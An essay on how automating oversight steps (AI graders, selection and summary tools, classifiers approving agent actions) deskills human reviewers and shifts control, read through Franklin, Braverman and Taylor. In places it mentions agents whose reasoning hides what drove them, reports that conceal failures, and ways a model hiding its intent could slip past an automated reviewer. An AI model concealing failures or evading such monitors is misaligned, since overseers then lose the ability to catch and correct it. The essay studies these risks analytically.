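# Deskilling and loss of human control when AI automates steps in oversight work

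## What overseeing an AI system involves, and which steps AI now performs

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is deliberate work by people to notice and correct harmful or mistaken behaviour of an AI system. For example, a radiologist checks a program's reading of a brain scan against the scan itself, and a bank employee reads what a customer-service chatbot told people last week. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. AI systems now produce far more than anyone can read, so overseers have begun to hand parts of their work to other AI systems, which pick out what deserves attention, summarise it and propose a verdict. Dividing the work this way raises old questions about what happens to the worker's skill and who controls the job, and a newer one about whether people still control the AI.

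### Models, agents and what people can inspect

Most current AI systems rest on a trained model, such as the language model behind a chatbot. Programmers set up a large mathematical function, often with billions of adjustable numbers, rather than writing its rules one by one. A training procedure then changes the numbers little by little until the function's outputs fit the examples or earn the scores that the developers supply. Anyone with access to the model can look at the numbers, but they can't tell just by reading them why the model gave one answer and not another. Researchers have so far been able to recover only parts of the explanation. A system is inspectable to the extent that people can examine and understand how it reaches a result. By this definition, a large trained model is only partly inspectable, unlike a spreadsheet formula.

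An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. The testing guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, treats an agent as a model together with its "harness", the ordinary software around it. The model proposes an action, and the harness executes it and passes back the result, repeating until the task ends. The record of each run, which engineers call a transcript, contains the agent's outputs, tool calls, written reasoning and intermediate results. Even a complete transcript can be misleading. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end its run by saying that it has booked the flight, but only a reservation in the airline's database shows that it did.

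Agents are harder to inspect than the models inside them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper reviewing others' research, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that components for planning, execution and evaluation may interact and obscure important information before a person sees any output. They also cite studies in which an agent's written reasoning did not reflect what drove its actions, and others in which agents' reports concealed failures. In practice, it can be impossible to tell why an agent chose a certain tool or changed its plan. Testing before release does not solve this problem, because developers build agents to handle situations that nobody has listed in advance. Somebody has to watch the agent at work or read the record afterwards, and the record gives only a partial view.

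### Five steps of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. This working definition came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Technology may support them, and the work is often spread over several people and organisations. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe, so an overseer who approves every case may achieve nothing.

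Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which overseers monitor the AI system, assess risk, decide what to do and intervene. In their hospital example, a radiologist notices that the AI tool has flagged a bleed that is not there, concludes that the error endangers the patient, decides to override the tool and corrects the report. Over longer periods, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many patients, and a clinical lead may suspend the tool for some conditions.

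Dividing oversight into five steps makes it easier to see which parts AI takes over: setting the standard for what counts as harmful or mistaken, choosing which cases to examine, gathering evidence on each case, judging the case against the standard, and deciding what to do, such as passing the case, correcting it, or stopping the system. Setting the standard is included because someone has to define the goals against which people assess risk. "Monitoring" is split into choosing cases and gathering evidence because different tools now do these two jobs.

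For example, an online retailer might let an AI agent handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the customer's identity and pays the refund. A small team of reviewers oversees the agent, and at first they do every step of the oversight themselves. They have agreed on what they will not accept: a payment without an identity check, a refund above the limit, or a false statement to a customer. Each morning they pull some records at random, some because a customer complained, and one or two on a hunch. They read each record from the first message to the last, check the payments database to see whether the money moved, and decide whether the agent did anything unacceptable. If something is badly wrong, they have the engineers switch the agent off.

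Then the retailer gives them an AI tool that picks the records. The reviewers still read whole records, but only those the tool ranks as suspicious. Somebody had to define "suspicious", so part of the standard is now in the tool's settings. Some months later, the retailer adds a tool that summarises each record, and the reviewers read one page instead of forty. They can still open the full record, but their schedule leaves little time to do so. Finally, the retailer adds a tool that proposes a verdict, which the reviewer confirms or rejects.

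The reviewers keep their formal right to decide throughout, but what they know when they use it changes. Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant signs of trouble must be available to the overseer, she must detect them, and she must interpret them correctly. Tools that pick and summarise records affect the first condition, because even an expert reviewer cannot interpret a detail that the summary left out. A proposed verdict affects interpretation, because the reviewer sees it before forming her own view.

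### Where AI performs these steps today

An AI evaluator is an AI system that grades, monitors or audits another AI system. The most common kind is the grader, which scores the record of an agent's work, or the result, against written criteria. According to Anthropic, Descript, which makes video-editing software, moved from grading its agent's work by hand to using AI graders. Its product team writes the criteria, and people periodically check the AI's grades against their own.

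According to Anthropic's guide, occasional human review is enough once such a system works reliably, but a team has to read many records to know whether its graders work. For example, Claude Opus 4.5, one of the company's models, at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce published research results. A researcher then looked into the details and found faults that nobody could have found from the score. The grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After the team fixed these faults and put the model in a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Part of the gain came from the new harness, so the difference between the two scores does not measure the grader's error alone.

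AI also chooses cases and gathers evidence. Anthropic uses auditing agents that pose as a user and hold long, hostile conversations with a model, which yields evidence that no human tester would have time to collect. Some investigations depend on such help. Ryan Greenblatt was the main analyst of records in an inquiry into an incident involving a swarm of AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He had to analyze more than a thousand extremely long records from agents that had run for several days, and he wrote that it was impossible to understand them without relying heavily on AI tools. The agents he used for the analysis were about as capable as the ones under investigation.

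The most widespread change is in who decides whether an agent may act. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user before it ran a command or changed a file. A classifier, a model that sorts proposed actions into allowed and blocked, now makes that decision by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives "approval fatigue" as a reason for automating the step, meaning that people stop paying attention to what they approve after enough requests. By the company's count, users approved 97% of requests, but most requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not by itself prove inattention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company made automatic review the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

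OpenAI has a similar arrangement for Codex, its programming agent. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and needs approval for anything beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automating that approval with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. A person would previously have had to review each of the other 720, but a separate AI agent reviewed them instead, approving 713 and refusing seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases, which left three for a person to consider. OpenAI's manual page for the feature, *Auto-review*, calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which is accurate because the rules on what needs approval stay the same.

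AI now also does some of the monitoring after the fact. To find out whether automatic review was safer than human approval, Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged. The model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. AI also performed several oversight steps here, since part of the evidence for letting one model approve actions came from another model's grades.

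People still set the standard for reviews, though often they are not the people who do the reviewing. At OpenAI, an AI reviewer examines every pull request (a proposed change to shared code). Its developers chose to let it miss slightly more real problems, reasoning that engineers bypass a tool that is noisy or slow. That may well be the right choice, but it also affects which errors will go unnoticed, and the developers made it for every engineer who relies on the review.

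### Three different losses

Discussions of these changes often treat several losses as one. Mitchell and colleagues summarise their thesis as "Oversight degrades the overseer." On their account, long use of agents weakens people's attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the field. People then approve what they have not examined, and end up outside the process they were supposed to supervise. Each step is plausible, but the account does not separate the loss of an overseer's skill, the loss of her say over her own work, and the loss of human control over AI, each of which can occur without the others.

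An overseer loses skill when she becomes worse at reading a record, seeing what is wrong in it and judging how much it matters. A newcomer may never acquire the skill. The organiser is whoever divides the work into steps and sets what each step must produce, whether a manager, a laboratory or a software vendor. Control shifts from the overseer to the organiser when the organiser starts to decide which cases she sees, in what form, and what counts as acceptable. People lose control over the AI system when neither the overseer nor the organiser can notice that it is going wrong, judge the problem correctly and change the outcome.

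Suppose the retailer's reviewers asked for the summarising tool themselves, wrote its instructions and can turn it off whenever they like. The summaries are accurate, the agent's mistakes are still found, and the engineers can stop the agent within a minute. After two years, a reviewer opens a full record and cannot follow it. She has lost skill, but she still controls her work, and the company still controls the agent as long as the summaries stay good.

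Suppose instead that the head of operations decides that reviewers will see only the cases the tool selects, for eight minutes each, and check them against a list the vendor wrote. The reviewers are as skilled as they were the week before, and if the tool selects well, the team may even catch more bad refunds. But the reviewers no longer decide which cases to examine, how long to spend on them or what to check. An experiment by Anthropic suggests that oversight can improve in practice even as people have less say in it. The company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the company's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. If the result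 holds even roughly in real work, a user who leaves approval to the classifier takes less part in the process, but the agent is under tighter control.

The third possibility is that the retailer loses control of its agent even though its reviewers keep their skill and independence. This could happen without any review tools, even if the reviewers went back to reading whole records against their own standard and were excellent at it. The agent might record that it checked a customer's identity, and give sensible reasons for the payment, when no check took place and the component that skipped it keeps no log. Or the agent might pay out a thousand refunds in the minute before anyone opens the first record. Trębacz and colleagues concede a comparable limit in their own system, where a model that hides its intent could submit a request that looks harmless, or act inside the sandbox, which the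 reviewing agent never inspects.

In practice, these losses worsen one another. Reviewers who can no longer read a full record cannot tell when the summaries get worse, and they can contribute little when a manager proposes to change what the tool selects. Once a company has let go of the last reviewers who can read a full record, none of its staff can check the tool it depends on. The losses still need different remedies. Regular practice on full records would restore a reviewer's skill but give her no say in which cases are selected, and neither the skill nor the say would protect the retailer from an agent whose record is false.

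## Holistic and prescriptive technologies

As the retailer added tools, its reviewers kept the right to decide on each refund but lost their say in which cases they saw and in what form. Other workers went through something similar long before AI. Ursula Franklin's *The Real World of Technology* (1990) distinguished ways of working that leave the worker in control of a job from ways that move control to whoever planned it. Franklin, a metallurgist at the University of Toronto, had studied how ancient foundries organised their labour. Her book grew out of her 1989 Massey Lectures on Canadian public radio.

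### Technology as practice

Franklin uses "technology" to mean a practice, a way of doing something, which includes organisation, procedures, vocabulary and habits of mind as well as equipment. She follows the economist Kenneth Boulding, who remarked that there is a technology of prayer as well as of ploughing. In the preface to the revised edition of *The Real World of Technology* (1999), she described technology as "the way things are done around here". By this definition, two review teams with the same software may have different technologies if one team reads records in pairs and argues about them while the other works through a queue.

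A practice can also come to define the activity. In Franklin's example, once teaching means what trained people do in a particular place, nobody gets credit for what they learn by working alongside someone. The same could happen to oversight. If the retailer counts a case as reviewed only when someone has clicked through it in the tool, phoning a customer about an odd refund doesn't count as review.

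In a holistic technology, the worker controls the process from beginning to end. A potter decides how thick the wall should be while she is making the pot, drawing on her experience of earlier pots. Holistic workers may cooperate and specialise, but they specialise by product. Franklin quotes the anthropologist Melville Herskovits on societies where one woman makes pots for everyday use and another makes them only for religious rites. He hardly ever found one woman gathering the clay, another shaping it and a third firing the pots. Franklin calls specialisation by process prescriptive technology. It divides a job into clearly identifiable steps, and a separate worker or group carries out each one, needing only the skills for that step.

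### Bronze casting and control

Her main example, from her own research, is the casting of large bronze ritual vessels in Chinese foundries around 1200 BC, under the Shang dynasty. A model builder first made a full-size model, usually of clay, with all its decoration. Potters covered the model with layers of clay, let the coating dry, cut it into segments, removed these and fired them. They then reassembled the segments around a core, leaving a gap into which metalworkers poured molten bronze. Some cauldrons weighed 800 kilograms or more, and technical studies such as X-rays show that the founders cast them essentially in one pour. Groups of workers therefore had to handle about a thousand kilograms of liquid metal at more than 1,000°C, with many crucibles ready at about the same time.

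Of all these people, the designer had to know the whole process, because every later step depended on the model. The potter who made the mould had little room for judgement, since others had already decided what counted as right. An article in Times Higher Education places the foundries in a gradual rise of factory organisation in China, which later spread to iron casting and ceramics. According to the article, a worker could decorate a mould by peeling a clay impression off a reusable pattern block instead of carving the design. The maker of the block had already chosen the pattern.

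Franklin also distinguishes work-related technologies, which make a job easier, from control-related technologies, which increase control over it. A stand-alone word processor is work-related. An employer who links several into a system can time the typists, break up their assignments and monitor how they interact. An arrangement can be control-related without being prescriptive, or the reverse, although Liberties' *Democracy Dies in the Techno-Dump*, a later essay on Franklin, equates the two. For example, an employer can time a typist who still drafts, lays out and corrects a whole document herself. The retailer's summarising tool is likewise work-related as long as it only saves reading time. If it also logs how long each reviewer spends on a page, and a manager sets quotas from the log, it becomes control-related, even if the summaries don't change.

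### The argument in three premises

Franklin believes that prescriptive technologies shape people as well as products. Her argument has three premises:

1. When different people carry out the steps of a job separately, somebody must specify beforehand what each step has to produce.
2. Whoever specifies the steps controls the work.
3. People who work in this way grow used to it, until they regard outside control and their own compliance as normal.

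She concludes that prescriptive technologies are, in political terms, "designs for compliance".

Bronze casting shows why some work needs precise specification. If a potter gets one segment wrong, the mould will not close, and nobody can correct the mistake once the metal is flowing. But organising the work differently can make precision less important. Franklin examined slag from an ancient Peruvian site where people had smelted copper in many small furnaces, no larger than soup pots. Most of the workers were ordinary people who owed labour as a tax. They broke up the cooled contents and separated out the copper, and only the remelting and alloying needed skilled artisans. Franklin argues that technical requirements do not usually dictate how people organise a job. The example also suggests that an organiser can specify less when a later worker can make up for variation in an earlier step.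 A human reviewer can handle an odd case that a colleague passes on with a scribbled note, but a simple program that accepts only four codes cannot.

The claim that whoever specifies the steps controls the work needs further qualification, because workers sometimes specify the steps themselves. Franklin mentions Robert Owen, a nineteenth-century British reformer who proposed profit-sharing and cooperative labour practices to address who controls the workplace. A cooperative foundry could divide casting into the same steps and let its members vote on them. Each potter would still have to follow the specification, but he would have had a say in it.

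A specification may also leave a great deal open. Engineers designed the early telephone system, but by Franklin's account the operators discovered what it could be used for. They relayed messages, arranged conference calls and gave subscribers hourly results of the 1892 American presidential election. Even a tight specification does not guarantee control, since people find ingenious ways to sabotage plans imposed on them. Franklin thinks plans often fail because the planners ignored how people would react. An organiser therefore gains most control when the specification leaves little open and the workers cannot change or get round it. The organiser must also understand the process, as the designer of the bronze vessel did, or may control the workers without getting the intended result.

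The weakest premise is that prescriptive work teaches people to comply. Franklin argues that early experience of it helped to form Chinese political thought and behaviour, including the early bureaucracy and the imperial examinations. But China is one civilisation, and many other things shaped it. Workers in the Roman world also mass-produced pottery by divided labour, so a comparison with Rome would have tested the claim better. Her account of eighteenth-century France, which draws on the historian Michel Foucault, is also consistent with compliance coming first. Schools, armies and workshops there had adopted detailed discipline before the Industrial Revolution, and she says that machinery added to these patterns of control but did not create them. People who were already used to obeying may have accepted divided work more easily.

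Workers also resisted. Franklin argues that the Luddites and other opponents of factory machinery saw clearly that they would lose their autonomy. Their resistance is not decisive against her claim, because they had known another way of working and her claim is mainly about people who have not. A reviewer who joins the retailer after it has installed all three tools might well assume that reviewing simply means working through a queue of proposed verdicts. The lectures provide no evidence on whether this would make her more compliant. But part of Franklin's argument holds even if it would not, because a reviewer who resents her list of checks every day still has no occasion to judge what the list leaves out.

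### What she concedes

Franklin calls prescriptive technologies "exceedingly effective and efficient" and credits them with important products that have raised living standards. She quotes William Petty, who wrote in the 1680s that a watch would be better and cheaper if different men made the wheels, the spring, the dial plate and the case. Divided work can also produce masterpieces. Franklin's chief example of prescriptive work is the casting of Shang bronzes about three thousand years ago, and she admires the results. Eno (2010), in *Shang Ritual Bronzes*, a university course text, holds that no other Bronze Age culture matched the aesthetic perfection of the Shang vessels. Franklin's lectures are therefore hard to read as nostalgia, although a contributor to the Humanist online discussion group, in a posting called *The Real World of Technology?*, found in them the story of a fall from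 a golden, holistic age to an iron, prescriptive one. The contributor admitted that this oversimplified her argument.

Once a foundry has divided the work, somebody must prescribe each step precisely enough to fit the next, or the vessel will fail. But not every task needs to be divided. In Franklin's view, tasks that require care for people or nature, or immediate feedback and adjustment, are best done holistically, and she complains that organisers now apply prescriptive methods to these as well. Oversight contains both kinds of task. Checking that each refund has an identity check behind it is repetitive, and a fixed procedure suits it well. But a reviewer may also notice that the agent has begun to treat angry customers more generously than polite ones. Nobody will have written a step for that, so she has to decide what to look at next from what she has just seen.

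### Hard cases

Suppose a surgical team reads a printed list aloud before the first incision to confirm the patient's name, the operation and the side of the body. Somebody else wrote the list and the team may not skip an item, so this part of the work is prescriptive. The rest of the operation still depends on the surgeon's judgement, because the list has no instructions on how to cut or what to do if she finds something unexpected. Franklin did not object to checklists as such, and in her last lecture she proposed one for public projects. Its seven questions include whether a project promotes justice and whether it favours the reversible over the irreversible. She wanted people to discuss the list in public and expand it as needed. A surgical team that can amend its list after a near miss has similar control. The list becomes a means of controlling the staff if the hospital instead counts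 the ticks and disciplines anyone who questions an item.

A scoring rubric, a set of written criteria with points attached, is harder to classify. Suppose an examination board writes a rubric and hires ten markers to apply it. Each marker grades whole essays, so the work is not divided into steps done by different people. But the board has decided in advance what counts as good, and a marker cannot award points for an excellent argument that the rubric doesn't cover. Franklin describes prescriptive work as having both separate workers for separate steps and outside control of the process, and marking with a rubric has only the outside control. Her lectures include another such case. Army regulations from 1743 specified thirteen steps for raising a weapon to the shoulder, and a single soldier performed all of them without making any decisions.

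Franklin's main concern is control, so it makes sense to classify work as prescriptive or not by who controls it. By that test, the board's markers work prescriptively, while a teacher who writes a rubric for her own class, and rewrites it when it rewards the wrong things, does not. The board would have to do more than invite comments to change the markers' position. Franklin distinguishes feedback, which improves how a system performs within its design, from reciprocity, a give and take that may change the assumptions behind the design. A marker who reports that a criterion is ambiguous gives feedback. Reciprocity requires that she can also argue that the rubric rewards the wrong kind of essay, and that the board might change it as a result.

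How holistic the work is when one person uses a chatbot depends on how she uses it. A shopkeeper who uses one to write to her landlord has no manager and no prescribed steps. She decides what to ask for, throws out drafts she dislikes and sends the letter when she is satisfied. But the chatbot makes many of the small decisions a letter writer would normally make along the way, the kind the potter makes about the thickness of the wall. The developer has also made some choices she cannot negotiate, such as which requests the chatbot will refuse. Her work is largely holistic if she reads the draft critically and changes what is wrong, but less so if she sends whatever comes back.

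An office could use the same chatbot as the shopkeeper in a way that leaves no clerk in control of writing a letter. The employer could write the chatbot's instructions, give one clerk the job of pasting in complaints and another the job of approving replies, and time them both. Franklin describes a similar change in sewing. Manufacturers advertised the sewing machine, on sale from 1851, as a release from the drudgery of hand-sewing, but sewing then moved into sweatshops, where one woman sewed up sleeves, another put them in and another made buttonholes. Franklin expected something similar to happen with the personal computer, whose early users felt they had choice and control.

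### The retailer's reviewers, stage by stage

Before the retailer bought any tools, its reviewers worked holistically as a team. They had agreed on the standard, and they chose cases at random, from complaints or on a hunch, and followed each one to a decision. They could have specialised by product, with one reviewing electronics and another clothing, and still controlled the whole process.

The tool that picks records takes over only one step, but reviewers can then no longer follow their hunches about which records to read. If they can still pull ten records of their own each morning, they keep part of that choice. With the summarising tool, someone else also decides how the evidence is presented, and a reviewer can do her day's work knowing only how to read a one-page summary. Once the third tool proposes a verdict, she only compares it with the summary and confirms or rejects it. Her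 work is then fully prescriptive, even though software rather than other people performs the neighbouring steps. Franklin already describes nineteenth-century factory owners who wanted their remaining workers to do tasks that machines paced and controlled. The exception is a team that wrote the tools' instructions itself and can change them or switch the tools off. Its members, like the cooperative founders, carry out what they decided together.

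In the foundry, whoever designed the mould knew what the potter had to produce. With an AI tool, one step may not be fully specified by anybody, even though the separate steps fit together well enough for the work to go on. The retailer's head of operations may have asked for "suspicious" records without anyone having written down what the trained model treats as suspicious. The reviewers have lost control over the choice of cases, but he has gained only some of it. He can replace the tool or change its instructions, but he may not be able to say why it passed over a particular record. Franklin's argument assumes that the organiser gains the control the worker loses, but when a system is only partly inspectable, some of that control may go to nobody.

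### Directing a task without being able to judge it

Suppose the retailer asks a reviewer with no accounting training to audit a quarter's refunds with an AI agent. She sets the goal, approves the agent's plan, tells it when to continue and signs the final report. She is in charge from beginning to end, and nobody has assigned her a step to perform, but she cannot tell whether the report is right.

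The reviewer can direct or stop the process at any point, but that authority alone does not make her work holistic. In Franklin's account, success in holistic work depends on personal judgement, knowledge of the total work process and the ability to discern which variables are essential at any one time. A potter can see when the wall of a pot is too thin and change it, whereas the reviewer can order a change but has no way of knowing that one is needed. Her work is not prescriptive either, since nobody has laid down how she must do it. She resembles a customer who commissions a pot and visits the workshop every day. The same question of classification arises for developers who direct coding agents, though many of them can read what the agents produce.

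A holistic worker can control her work without understanding everything she uses. A potter may know nothing of the chemistry of her glaze, but she has seen how it behaves in the kiln and can tell a good result from a bad one. The reviewer could acquire some of that ability without becoming an accountant. She might take twenty refunds from the quarter, trace each payment in the database herself and compare the results with the report. If three of the twenty disagree with it, she has grounds to have the agent redo the work and some idea of what to tell it. She would still miss any kind of error that did not appear in those twenty payments.

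## The separation of design from execution

In Franklin's account, whoever specifies the steps of a job controls it. But an employer who hires skilled workers may know too little about their work to specify more than the product and the deadline. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman explained that employers solve this problem by having some people design the work and others carry it out, which he called the separation of conception from execution. Braverman opposed this arrangement. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) recounts that he was a committed socialist who had been a metalworker during the Depression. Advocates of the arrangement had described it long before him, and they began with wages rather than control.

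### Paying for skill only where a job needs it

Adam Smith attributed the high output of divided work to practice, saved time and new machinery. In 1832 Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early calculating engines, added a reason that he thought more important. The parts of a job require different levels of skill. An employer who gives the whole job to one person must hire somebody capable of the hardest part and pay that person's rate for the easy parts too. If the employer divides the job, he can buy only as much of each skill as he needs. Babbage found that daily pay in the English pin trade ranged from fourpence-halfpenny for a boy who helped make the heads to six shillings for the man who tinned the pins. He calculated that if the six-shilling man made the whole pin, even at the same speed, the labour would cost three and three-quarter times as much.

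The same calculation can be applied to the retailer's refund reviews, using invented figures. Five reviewers earn £40 an hour and work eight hours a day. Each case takes half an hour, so they finish 80 cases a day at a cost of £1,600. They spend 24 minutes of each case collecting messages, order histories and payment entries, and six minutes judging them. If clerks at £15 an hour do the collecting, the same 80 cases take 32 hours of clerks' time (£480) and eight hours of a reviewer's time (£320). The daily cost falls by half, to £800, although nobody works faster.

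The retailer now needs one skilled reviewer instead of five, and the other four jobs require little knowledge of fraud. It also needs a statement of what the clerks must collect, which it didn't need before. If software does the collecting for £1 a case, the daily bill falls to £400. The reviewer's £320 is four-fifths of that, so any large further saving has to come from her part of the work. The calculation assumes throughout that she can judge a case as well from a file someone else has put together as from her own search, but the retailer can't tell from the wage figures whether she can.

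Braverman thought this incentive governed work of every kind under capitalism. He quotes a description of a slaughterhouse where work on the hide alone was divided into nine positions at eight rates of pay. Babbage had pointed out that the principle also applies to mental work. After the Revolution, the French government wanted an enormous set of mathematical tables, and Gaspard de Prony, the engineer in charge, decided to divide the labour as pin-makers did. Five or six eminent mathematicians chose the formulae. Seven or eight competent ones turned these into numbers and handed out the sums, and between sixty and eighty people did them using only addition and subtraction. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, yet they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

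De Prony's tables are good evidence that a job can require less skill and still be done correctly. But the project had two advantages that most oversight lacks: the mathematicians could specify every sum completely, and the organisers could check the results independently of the people who produced them. The second group could verify the calculations without repeating them, and two workshops did the same sums separately as a check on each other. A retailer that hands the collecting to clerks or software would need a similar check, such as a second search of a few cases by someone who hasn't seen the first.

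### Taylor's programme and Braverman's three principles

Babbage explained why an employer would divide a job, but dividing it requires knowledge that the workers may have and the employer may not. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who had apprenticed as a patternmaker and machinist, met this problem when he became gang boss of the lathe department at the Midvale Steel Works. By his estimate, the machinists had agreed to produce about a third of what they could, to protect themselves under the piece-rate system. He fought them over it for two or three years. Before he began, he made the managers promise to take his word against that of any fifty men in the shop. He expected the men to produce plenty of evidence that he was wrong, which the managers could not have judged for themselves.

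*Principles of Scientific Management* (Taylor, 1911) described how even the most experienced managers of the older kind let their workmen decide how to do the work and tried to win their "initiative", meaning their effort, ingenuity and traditional knowledge. Taylor wanted managers to hold this knowledge instead. Braverman drew three principles from Taylor's programme that together describe how control passes from workers to the people who organise their work.

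First, managers gather the workers' knowledge and reduce it to rules. Taylor's chief example was metal cutting, in which a machinist had to account for twelve variables, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut. Taylor spent 26 years testing these variables, starting in 1880. He recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 trials, which used more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. He condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best settings for each job, and his machinists then had to follow instructions worked out from it.

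Second, managers keep the planning to themselves. Taylor wanted "all possible brain work" to move from the shop to a planning department. When a House of Representatives committee pressed him on why workmen should not develop the science of their own trades, he answered that many were clever enough but had neither the time nor the money for experiments. *The Principles of Scientific Management* adds that a workman who discovered a quicker method would keep it secret to earn more, whereas managers would teach it to everybody. The point about secrecy has some force, since knowledge that a few people keep to themselves is lost when they leave. The point about money, as Braverman says, is about who can pay for the study. It does not show that managers have to do the planning, since an employer could just as well pay machinists to run the trials and keep the results.

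Third, managers use their monopoly of knowledge to control each step. In Taylor's scheme, managers told each workman at least a day ahead what to do, how to do it, and exactly how long to take. His most famous story concerns labourers loading pig iron at Bethlehem Steel, who had only to decide when to lift and when to rest. A man with a watch made both decisions for a labourer Taylor called Schmidt, who loaded 47½ tons a day instead of the usual 12½, for $1.85 instead of $1.15. Taylor admitted that only about one man in eight could keep up this pace. Braverman calls Taylor's records crude and most of his experiments mere demonstrations, so the tonnage is poor evidence for the method. But the story does show that an organiser may need to take over only a few decisions to control a simple job.

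At the retailer, the sequence might begin with analysts who sit beside the reviewers for a month and write down what makes them stop at a record. The reviewers still have as much control as before, and could use the notes to train newcomers or to argue with one another about which signs matter. They lose control when the retailer gives the notes to a separate team, which revises them without consulting the reviewers and turns them into settings for the selection tool. After that, the retailer can easily send out each case with a list of checks and a time limit. Most of the loss of control comes from the handover to the separate team, because reviewers who don't know why a check is on the list cannot show that it has stopped being useful.

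Braverman preferred "conception and execution" to the more familiar "mental and manual labour" because employers subdivide office work in the same way as manual work. Taylor had already warned that planners must never stand about waiting for work. Braverman listed checking, inspecting and recording among the activities that managers had moved from the shop floor into offices. AI oversight consists largely of checking and recording, so the people who do it are successors to Taylor's office staff rather than his machinists. They already follow the agent's work indirectly, through records of what it did, and a manager can divide the reading of those records as easily as machine work.

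### Machine tools and the choice of design

Taylor's slide rule determined what the machinist should do, but he still had to work the machine. After the Second World War, engineers found two ways to make machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, run automatically. The historian David Noble compared the two methods to find out whether automation had to take the planning away from machinists.

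In 1946 and 1947, General Electric developed one of two methods of automating machine tools. Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* describes how the company's machine recorded a machinist's movements while he made a part and then reproduced them, so the program came from his skill. In the other method, numerical control, programmers in an office described the shape of the part mathematically and converted the description into commands for the cutting tool.

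In *Forces of Production*, Noble traces numerical control to John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer who used an IBM punched-card machine to calculate the position and depth of each cut in advance. In 1949 the Air Force, which needed aircraft wing parts with complicated contours, gave him $200,000 to build an automatic milling machine. Parsons hired a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a subcontractor, expecting it to supply know-how. By Noble's account, MIT habitually redefined military projects to suit its own research, and Parsons lost control of his project too.

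Numerical control became the industry's standard method, although the early machines performed poorly and were too expensive for small firms. The military spent $62 million on development alone. The developers assumed that writing the programs would be trivial because they did not appreciate how much machinists knew but had never put into words. Noble concludes that technology does not develop on its own, and that large corporations, universities, the armed forces and the outlook of engineers shaped numerical control. A method that relied on the machinist's knowledge was available, but powerful customers and designers invested in numerical control instead.

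The case is less convincing as evidence that anyone chose numerical control to weaken machinists. Parsons believed that his method made conventional machining skill unnecessary, but he advertised it mainly for its accuracy, speed and flexibility. The Air Force had already turned down proposals to make the wing parts by tracing a physical model, and a recording is no use for a shape that no machinist can cut by hand. Noble acknowledges that recording also had technical shortcomings. His argument is more persuasive for ordinary parts, which machinists already made well and a firm might have automated with recordings if anyone had developed the method further.

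Even a recording would not have guaranteed the machinist any control, because the firm could have kept the tape, run it on twenty machines and hired lower-paid workers to load the metal. That would have put Taylor's first principle into practice. Later machine tools had built-in computers that allowed operators to write or correct programs on the shop floor, but each firm decided whether to let them. Control depended on who could change the program as well as on whose knowledge went into it. Control of an AI review tool depends on the same two things, whether the retailer trains it on its own reviewers' past decisions, much as General Electric recorded its machinists, or has a vendor build it from written criteria.

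### Consent, discretion and rising skill

In their *Introduction* to a journal issue on Braverman's book, Anderson, Ling and Brophy (2026) observe that his influence has grown considerably over five decades. Much of it has come through people who disagreed with him. One objection is that he describes what managers intend but says little about how workers respond. The sociologist Michael Burawoy worked for ten months in the 1970s as a machine operator in an engine factory near Chicago, and described it in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). The operators treated their piece rates as a game they called "making out", in which they tried to beat the quota by enough to earn a bonus but not by so much that management would raise it. The game made dull work pass more quickly, and by playing it the operators came to accept the rules. Burawoy concluded that managers secure effort through consent as well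 as coercion, and that small choices left to workers help produce that consent.

Burawoy's argument suggests looking at what workers decide, because asking them whether they feel in control can give a misleading answer. Suppose the retailer lets its reviewers choose the order of their cases and posts a weekly table of who has cleared the most. They may enjoy the contest and feel that they run their own day, even though someone else still decides which cases reach them and what counts as a correct verdict.

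The economist Andrew Friedman objected in *Industry and Labour* (1977) that Taylor's system, which he called direct control, was only one of the strategies open to managers. Another was responsible autonomy, in which managers give workers status and latitude so that they will adapt to changing conditions in the firm's interest. Managers tend to use responsible autonomy with workers who are hard to replace or well organised. On this view, the retailer might send its ordinary reviewers a list of checks but let a senior fraud investigator follow her own leads, because directing her would do the firm more harm than good. But she has this discretion because the firm finds it useful, and she may lose it if a tool makes her easier to replace.

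Critics also disputed whether skill had fallen at all. According to Coombs, in *Labour and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman set out partly to resolve a contradiction in writing about automation, some of which held that automation required more training and skill. Taylor had already argued that labourers would move up to work that machinists used to do, and that machinists would become planners and foremen. Braverman replied that such promotions happen while an industry is growing and hide a long decline in skill. He argued that newcomers from farms, who never knew the older craft, take the divided job as normal, and that after a few generations the word "skill" means less.

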